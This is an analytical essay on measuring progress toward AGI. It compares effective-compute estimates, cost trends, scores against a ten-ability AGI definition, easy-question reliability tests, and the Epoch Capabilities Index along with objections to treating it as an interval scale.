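The price of reaching a given test score falls much faster than the compute needed for training. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price fell by a factor of about 13 a year across five tests of mathematics, science and games. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

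These are the prices of running a finished model. They depend on how many tokens the model writes and on the price of each token, which reflects the model's size, the cost of chips and the company's profit margin. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to reach about the same score. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. These numbers don't show how much compute went into training either model.

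A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one. This lowers the price of a score that some model has already reached but doesn't help reach a score that no model has, so the GPT-3 estimate excludes this method. Mistakenly using the figure of 13 times a year in Aschenbrenner's sum would add 3.9 orders of magnitude since GPT-4 instead of 1.7, enough to close his whole gap.

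Part of the fall in prices has commercial causes. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because the first company to reach that level can briefly charge a premium. One reader objected that investors subsidise the prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tries to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year in total. Aschenbrenner drew partly on price cuts when he estimated algorithmic progress, though he warned that price cuts might not match savings in training.

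### What one order of magnitude buys

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a numerical estimate instead of a comparison with schoolchildren. Redwood guesses that one order of magnitude of effective compute improves a model by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession. The same increase also makes it possible to run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast.

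A standard deviation measures how widely people differ. In a profession of two million, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone two above ranks about 50,000th. Someone four above ranks 63rd, and someone five above would be slightly better than the best person in the field.

The estimate comes mainly from exams that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took. Redwood converted each model's percentile among human test-takers into standard deviations and calculated the difference. GPT-4's lead was 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the law-school admission test and 1.9 on AP calculus, for an average of 1.2. GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more, so the average gain was roughly one standard deviation per order of magnitude. Depending on the exam and the compute estimate, the gain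 could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.9, and Redwood attaches "huge error bars" to its figure.

Other evidence suggests the same number or a higher one. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about one standard deviation better than the last in programming contests and on a mathematics exam, with roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning each time. The link between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations, and the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. Redwood gives the brain and Go estimates less weight because past language models are a closer precedent for future ones.

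This exchange rate lets us convert differences between people into compute. Redwood puts the median employee of an AI company at about 1.5 standard deviations above the median of the wider field, and the company's best few researchers at about 4.5. Closing that gap of three standard deviations would take 2.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or about two years at the 15-fold annual growth Redwood assumes.

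The same rate puts current models about four standard deviations above GPT-4, which already beat most people on school exams. This is believable for mathematics, where Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but hard to reconcile with the results on Epoch AI's office tasks. Exam scores may track effective compute quite well while the ability to do a job rises more slowly.

### Whether equal ratios bring equal gains

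Like any logarithmic count, Aschenbrenner's assumes that each tenfold increase adds about as much as the last. There is good evidence for some regular relationship. Aschenbrenner estimates that prediction error has followed a steady curve over about 15 orders of magnitude, and OpenAI found a smooth trend in coding performance over six.

A smooth curve doesn't show how useful the next step will be. Aschenbrenner says that finding a consistent trend is usually a matter of choosing the right logarithmic graph. That is a reason for caution, because a graph chosen for its straightness may not measure usefulness. Comparing models to schoolchildren also ranks them without measuring the distances between them, so the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 may have been larger or smaller than the step from GPT-4 to an expert researcher.

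The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match. Unhobbling seems to have increased the capability gained from each order of magnitude of compute, and that gain could shrink again when developers run out of easy changes.

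What goes into training has also changed. Until GPT-4, developers added more internet text as they added compute. Meta's Llama 3 used over 15 trillion tokens in 2024, while one large public archive of the web held about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner thought the limited supply of text might stall progress, though he expected companies to find a way around it. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has turned out to be a large part of the solution.

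That solution works best where a computer can mark the answer. Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers in AI, considers this limit the best argument against rapid progress. Most professional work involves vague goals, a lot of context and results that take months to judge, so extra compute could keep raising test scores while improving performance at jobs much less. He replies that long tasks break down into short ones, and that some skills carry over: o1 was trained largely on problems with clear answers and also got better at legal reasoning. The gap between Astra's mathematics and its office work suggests that skills do carry over, but only partly. If so, reaching Aschenbrenner's remote colleague would take more than the 1.2 to 1.9 orders of magnitude in his count.

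### Whether anyone can pay for the next orders of magnitude

Each further order of magnitude of raw compute costs several times as much as the last. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a run ten times larger comes 17 months later. Chips by then deliver about 1.8 times as much performance per dollar, so the larger run costs about 5.6 times as much as the earlier one. A run 100 times larger, 34 months later, costs about 32 times as much.

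Cost soon limits how far compute can grow. The hardware for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2028, about 2.3 orders of magnitude above Astra, would cost around $360 billion on one estimate. Four more orders of magnitude would cost some $450 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Companies can probably buy two or three more orders of magnitude of raw compute. If the gap is larger than that, better algorithms would have to cover the rest.

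Todd argued in 2025 that growth in both compute and algorithms would probably slow between 2028 and 2032. Compute is limited by money, chips and electricity. Algorithmic progress needs ever more researchers because each discovery makes the next one harder to find, and OpenAI could not keep repeating its growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025. Aschenbrenner agrees that the current pace is temporary. He expected effective compute to grow by about ten orders of magnitude this decade and much more slowly afterwards, so he concluded that AGI would most likely arrive before the slowdown or else might take a long time. Epoch AI is more optimistic about the years to 2030. It examined the possible bottlenecks and judged that the industry could probably overcome each one.

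The 2026 figures show some signs that growth in training compute is becoming harder to sustain. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. The largest training runs have grown faster than that because leading developers have been taking a larger share of the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Their share cannot keep rising forever. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5 times a year, each order of magnitude would take two and a half years instead of 17 months.

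Single sites are growing quickly too. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record-holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Unless someone builds a larger one first, the record would grow a little over twofold a year, well below the recent pace. Electricity is one constraint on growth. In mid-2026 a site equivalent to 700,000 H100s drew about 1.1 gigawatts, so one with ten times the capacity of Colossus 2 would need over 20 gigawatts at the same efficiency. All the AI computing in the world currently draws tens of gigawatts.

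Expanding AI compute increasingly requires outside funding. Tom's Hardware (2026) put capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at about $725 billion for the year, up 77%. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed capital spending by those four and Oracle on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, expansion depends on borrowing, reserves or new investors. On 5 November technology shares had their worst day in a year, which Reuters (2026) linked to doubts about financing and the returns on AI spending. A fall in share prices does not cancel data centres already under construction, and most of the compute for 2027 is probably safe, but it does make the sites needed for the following order of magnitude harder to finance.

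If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, effective compute would grow 2.25-fold a year instead of ninefold. The 1.2 to 1.9 orders of magnitude left in Aschenbrenner's count would then take 3.4 to 5.4 years instead of one or two, and the 4.6 left to reach Cotra's central requirement would take 13 years instead of 5. These times would be shorter if AI sped up the search for better algorithms.

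## Scoring models against a definition of AGI

Another way to measure progress, besides training compute, is to list the abilities that make up general intelligence, test a model on each one and add up the results. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for two OpenAI models. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in breadth and level of cognitive skill. On a scale where 100% is AGI, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. The remaining 43 percentage points do not necessarily represent 43% of the work.

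The definition has unusually broad support. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which grew out of a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Such tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory arranges dozens of narrow abilities under a few broad ones, and almost all major IQ tests now follow it.

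Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10% of the total score, and split that among narrower skills worth one to six points. For each skill, they adapted tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person has to infer the rule for sorting cards from being told which attempts were right. The framework describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so developers cannot simply train on the answers, but graders can disagree. The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%.

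A score of 100% requires mastery of every ability on the list, which is a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. The standard is also narrower than work-based definitions of AGI, because Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills and professional know-how. They warn that the score does not directly predict automation.

### Where the missing points are

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Missing | Where GPT-5 lost points |
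|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 | Everything |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 | All but reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 | Made-up facts (4), fluency (2) |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 | Perception, generation, reasoning, scanning |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 | Speech sounds, voice, rhythm, music |
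| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 | Finding rules (2), adaptation (1) |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 | |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** | |

The largest gap is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Both models scored zero because their connections stop changing after training, and a new session retains nothing from the last one. GPT-5 lost at least 16 more points on images and sound: 10 in visual and auditory processing, and 6 in working memory, where it got full marks for text.

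GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and the newer model scored 30 points higher 29 months later. At that rate, the score would reach 100% in early 2029. But more than half of the missing points (23 of 43) are in storage, retrieval and speed, where scores did not improve over that period and there is no progress to extrapolate.

### How hard each gap is to close

Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examine the gaps one by one in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. They sort advances by size: "business-as-usual" research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and "paradigm shifts" on the scale of the pre-trained transformer. They expect business as usual to close every gap except memory storage. Adam Khoja is also an author of the definition.

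Khoja and Hiscott's evidence is strongest where both an older and a newer model have taken the same test. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% fifteen months later, which closed 60% of the gap to the human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for places, the score rose from 38.8% to 59.7%, still below the human average. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did so far less often, so at least one company knew how to reduce the problem. They think the large companies have given audio low priority, since a small startup had better voice models than they did.

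They also argue that models lose most of their reasoning points because of poor visual perception. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description of each puzzle than when given the picture. A later paper, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), supports this. It sorted 8,573 wrong answers to intuitive visual questions by cause and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to failure to infer something hidden, and only 5% to abstract reasoning.

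The argument for expecting improvement is weaker for intuitive physics. In 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott expected improvement mainly because general progress tends to raise every score, but some researchers, such as Yann LeCun, think this ability needs a more fundamental advance.

Khoja and Hiscott think one standard breakthrough may be enough to close the gap in memory storage. They call this gap the most uncertain, and they are optimistic largely because it now gets attention and company leaders have said that promising ideas are close to existing methods. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. No model can pass 95% without memory storage, because the other nine domains add up to only 90%.

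### What the models of 2026 might score

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In April, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* expected GPT-5.4 to beat GPT-5's score when running as an agent, mostly because of better memory. For vision, newer test results show large but uneven gains.

*FlowBench* (2026) tests whether a model can work out how a scene changes when something in it moves. On questions about relative position, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2% of the time and people 87.2%. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another, Astra scored 85.6% and people 71.3%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides sight into 21 abilities. Astra came first outright in 11 of them, but Qwen-3.8-Max beat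 it at perceiving colour. For 16% of the 2,876 items, all eight models tested before Astra failed on every attempt.

Astra's score on memory storage is harder to estimate. OpenAI's coding tool Codex lets it keep notes when its context window fills up and search what it wrote and read earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a workaround a "capability contortion", meaning the use of a strong ability to make up for a missing one. They argue that using a long working memory as storage takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

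However, several of the paper's own test questions could be answered from good notes, such as those about yesterday's shopping list or the topic of an earlier conversation. Others are harder to pass with notes, such as applying a user's past corrections unprompted. A grader who accepts notes as memory could give Astra several of the ten points. A grader who requires lasting changes to the model itself would give it none, which would cap its total at 90%.

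### From missing points to remaining effort

Khoja and Hiscott begin their article by saying that the framework puts AI "already halfway to AGI". AI would be halfway in terms of effort only if each point took about the same amount of work to gain.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten domains equally is a choice. Moderate changes to the weights make a moderate difference. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. Extreme weights would matter much more, because GPT-5 averaged 90% on four domains (knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning) and 35% on the other six. Someone who considers those four the core of intelligence will think GPT-5 is nearly an AGI, while someone who wants an AI colleague that remembers last week will disagree.

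Even with better weights, points would not measure effort, because weights reflect how much an ability matters, not how hard it is to build. Recognising speech and avoiding made-up facts are worth four points each. GPT-5 earned all four for speech, which was already a mature technology, and none for avoiding made-up facts, despite more than two years of work since GPT-4. Like a count of orders of magnitude, the score also lacks a natural starting point. GPT-4's 27% reflects everything the field had done up to 2023, including the decades in which its programs would have scored close to zero.

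The last points could be the hardest to gain, as the last improvements often are in engineering, but the score doesn't show whether they are. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out in *On the Measure of a Model* that two systems can have the same average while one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other only at trivial ones. They propose plotting success against difficulty and examining the shape of the curve. Many of GPT-5's missing points are, surprisingly, for things people find easy, such as recalling what they heard yesterday, but a task that is easy for a person can still be hard to build into a machine.

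A total also treats a strength as compensation for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no memory is not general, however good its mathematics. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of stricter ones:

score = (average of each domain score raised to the power *p*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores reduce the result more. When *p* is 0, the result is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. Fourati averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is based on the first version of the definition, in which it scored 58%.

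These low figures depend heavily on how Fourati handles a zero. A single zero score would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces it with a millionth of the full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing it with a hundredth would give 39%, though nobody could notice the difference between memories that work a millionth and a hundredth as well as a person's. In his simulation, raising the memory storage score from 0 to 30% raises the ordinary average from 58% to 61% and the geometric mean from 16% to 55%. The geometric mean therefore makes GPT-5 look much further from AGI, but it also makes a partial improvement in one ability look like nearly half of the remaining distance. Neither average measures how hard that improvement would be to achieve.

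Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and they say that a system that scored 90% but had no memory storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Those scores provide a good list of what is missing. Khoja and Hiscott consider what kind of advance each item needs, which is a better guide to the remaining effort than the 43%. They conclude that the remaining work is one breakthrough and a lot of ordinary engineering.

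### Claims that AGI has arrived

Company leaders have also given percentages, but not based on a list of abilities. Around the start of April 2026, in the interview Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said he was "basically like 70-80% there" on whether AGI had arrived. By AGI he meant AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, even if its abilities remain uneven. He expected it within a couple of years and admitted that where to draw the line was more a vibe than a science.

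Five months later, after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." If his percentages measured effort, the last 20 to 30% took five months, but they more likely reflected how impressed he was. Astra also seems to fall short of his own definition, since it failed more than a quarter of the computer-use test.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said before April that AGI was here. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) reports that his standard was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. On 6 September he posted "AGI has arrived" without defining the term, and Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang has a commercial interest in the claim, because Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI's models run.

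The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence over the past 75 years. The society, which is linked to the field's academic conference and journal, noted that none of these tests is generally accepted. Some are conversational, such as Turing's imitation game, for which the society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models. Others involve a robot making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, enrolling as a student or holding ordinary jobs.

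Astra had impressive results on many of the newer tests. It scored between 63% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, depending on the software around it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the puzzles' makers still declined to call it AGI. Astra also scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had tested it on several of the other proposed dimensions. The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, for instance, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra formalised and checked it. So the society's comparison doesn't support Brockman, but it also doesn't show that Astra falls short on every count.

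The society's list includes ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose for a bet about the end of 2027. They range from following the plot of a new film to making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and success at eight would count as strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* complains that Marcus helped write the 2025 definition and then pointed to these harder tasks when Astra appeared. It is fair to object to the higher threshold, since most well-educated adults will never win a Nobel Prize. But the objection does not show that Astra meets the 2025 definition, and nobody has published Astra's score on it. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls the model a genuine advance and says the key question is how robust its new abilities are.

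### The floor of ability

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be very surprised if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic search for such things. It uses easy questions to measure how often a model fails at basic tasks it should be able to do, whereas ordinary benchmarks use ever harder questions to find the most a model can do.

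The researchers, all at Google, wrote questions that were easy to explain and needed no expertise, and kept only those that at least one of several recent models had got wrong. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. For each question, the researchers wrote a family of variants that changed names, layout or other details but needed the same skill. Four people tried each original question without a computer's help, and the researchers kept the family only if at least three answered correctly. They also removed ambiguous items, which left 136 families of four questions, 544 in all.

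Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The stricter score takes a family of four questions, draws four of the six answers to each at random, and gives the chance that all 16 are correct. A single error in a family's 24 answers cuts this score to one third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four answers from the affected question's six avoid the error. On this measure the top five averaged 86%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

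For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the drop from 98% to 92% comes mostly from a few questions it fails nearly every time, rather than from occasional carelessness. If its errors were random, a 97.8% success rate would give it only a 70% chance of 16 correct answers in a row. It does much better because it almost never fails the other questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from inconsistency.

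An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision. This fits Khoja and Hiscott's view that the bottleneck is perception rather than reasoning, and suggests that longer thinking will not close the gap.

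The exam does not show that models are less reliable than people. On the final questions a single person was right 91% of the time, less often than the best models, and nobody asked people to answer 16 times in a row. The selection of questions also favoured people. A question was included only if a model had got it wrong, and the researchers discarded questions that too many people missed. Before that, people had scored only 80%. People and models also tend to fail on different kinds of question. People did worst on logic, which models almost always got right, and did well on counting objects, which was among the models' weakest areas.

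Models are quickly getting better at simple questions they used to fail. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had a strict score of 83.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released by mid-November, scored 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. These gains count against the idea that the last simple failures must be the slowest to fix. However, the questions came from the mistakes of models released by the spring of 2026, and a new exam built from the latest models' mistakes would start with lower scores again.

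## The Epoch Capabilities Index and whether capability can be measured on a scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number per model. It compares models with one another, whereas a list of abilities compares a model with a person. Single benchmarks track long-run progress poorly because most are useful for only one to three years. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a hard practice exam for mathematics competitions. GPT-5 scored 87% on the same exam two and a half years later. GSM8K was already too easy for GPT-4 and OTIS Mock AIME was still far too hard, so neither measures the distance between the two models well.

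### How the index works

Epoch AI builds the index from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model should score 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

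A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together most closely reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Models that took several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose one model scores 73% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one, and both slopes are 1. Its capability is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and two units below the hard test's, so the hard test is three units more difficult. A second model takes only the easy test and scores 88%, which puts it two units above that test. A third takes only the hard test and scores 50%, which puts it level with that test and so three units above the easy one. The third model is therefore one unit more capable than the second.

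The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark. On that scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One original unit equals about 24 points on this index, which has no maximum.

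| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

These values are uncertain by several points, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130 for GPT-4 and 159 to 166 for Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, which may explain part of the jump between the last two rows.

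Epoch AI extended the trend since September 2024, a rise of 14 points a year, and projected a score of 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. GPT-6 Astra scored almost exactly on the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the top of the range, about five months ahead of the trend, but this result is too little evidence to show that progress has sped up again.

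### Whether progress has accelerated

The evidence for an earlier acceleration is better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examines four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. It fits eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

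A flexible curve can match past data well and still predict badly, so the researchers fitted each curve to only the early data and checked its predictions for the following six months. They repeated the test, adding one data point each time, until they had used all the data.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the study doesn't establish whether progress is still speeding up or now continues at a faster constant rate.

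WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

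Ho and colleagues had found a similar acceleration with a simpler method. In their data, progress became 1.95 times as fast around April 2024. But their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of tests on artificial data that contained none. The April study is more convincing because it tests predictions and uses more than one measure.

### What a point is worth

The index is a reasonable guide to how far models have come and how fast, but no point on it represents AGI. The benchmark results give no reason to prefer, for example, 200 or 250 as the score for AGI. At 200, models would have covered 65% of the distance from GPT-4, and the rest would take a little under two years at the recent rate. At 250, they would have covered 39%, and the rest would take more than five years.

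Comparing the points with a familiar improvement can give them meaning. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 24 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 is another 24 points above GPT-5. Ho and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison, but they acknowledge that people's impressions of models are vague and that it is hard to know what tasks a model two such steps ahead could do. Impressions can also contradict the scale. Many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the later step was possibly twice as large by Ho and colleagues' method. Scores for the oldest models are sparse, which may explain some of the disagreement.

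Index points also correspond to changes in time horizon and training compute. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute by comparing Meta's Llama models of different sizes, which shared a training recipe within each generation. On average, ten times the training compute added about nine points on the index, or 0.39 in the units Ho and colleagues used.

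At nine points per order of magnitude, the 48 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2 equal about five orders of magnitude of effective compute. Estimates based on the three generations of Llama range from four to seven. Five was Aschenbrenner's best guess for the distance from GPT-4 to AGI. But Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that these two models, the highest-scoring on the index, both fell short on Epoch AI's office tasks. Five orders of magnitude may not be enough, or the conversion may overstate the gain, since it extrapolates from older and smaller models and includes gains from post-training that Aschenbrenner counted separately.

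*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates from 93 model versions that a model one standard deviation higher on the ECI has about eight times the demand, other things being equal. The frontier rises by a little more than one standard deviation a year, so a model that stayed the same would lose about 90% of its demand within a year. But customers choose among the models on sale, so the estimate measures the value of being ahead of competitors and is little help in judging the distance to AGI.

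A single number also hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead in software engineering. More importantly for the remaining gap, lacking an ability doesn't lower a model's score if none of the 41 benchmarks tests it. GPT-5 lost ten points on the ten-ability definition because it lacked long-term memory, but a model could keep rising on the index without gaining that ability.

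### Lewis's objection to every scale

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (August 2026) that the problem is more fundamental than a missing AGI mark. He holds that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, one on which each step represents the same amount. Celsius is an interval scale because the increase from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the increase from 20 to 30. If capability has no such scale, "half the distance is left" has no fixed meaning, even for people who agree on what counts as AGI.

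Lewis separates two steps that people often take without noticing, one from a test score to the ability it measures and the other from that ability to what people care about. Both steps usually preserve order, so someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. But neither step preserves the size of a difference, so it would be absurd to call the first person 50% better at maths.

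Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the choice of the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which scores rise in a straight line between 0 and 100%, and it matched the data equally well. The method also assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

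Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because the broad picture changes little under any sensible choice. He is more worried that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Since 2024, many new benchmarks have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. These benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. Reasoning models may therefore have risen faster on the index partly because benchmarks shifted towards their strengths.

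METR's time horizon also combines several sets of tasks, so Lewis suspects that the same effect could have produced its acceleration. If he is right, the agreement between the measures in Epoch AI's study is weaker evidence than it looks. He calls his case far from conclusive, since steeper benchmarks and a real acceleration could have arrived at the same time. WeirdML doesn't settle the matter, because a fixed set of tasks would show no acceleration if the acceleration elsewhere came from changing tests, or if developers had improved only skills it doesn't test.

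Comparisons that need only the order or direction of results are safer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, measures how far the models in those papers fall short of the frontier. Two of its main results kept the same direction when it replaced the ECI with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

### One set of results on three axes

Suppose a developer releases one model a year, gives each the same test, and counts a score of 98% as AGI. The odds in the last column are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The ECI's formula uses log-odds as its units when the slope is 1.

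| Model | Score | Log-odds | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Year 2 | 73% | 1 | 2.7 |
| Year 3 | 88% | 2 | 7.4 |
| Year 4 | 95% | 3 | 20.1 |
| AGI threshold | 98% | 4 | 54.6 |

Progress is slowing when measured by score (yearly gains of 23, 15 and 7 points), steady in log-odds, and speeding up in odds (yearly gains of 1.7, 4.7 and 12.7).

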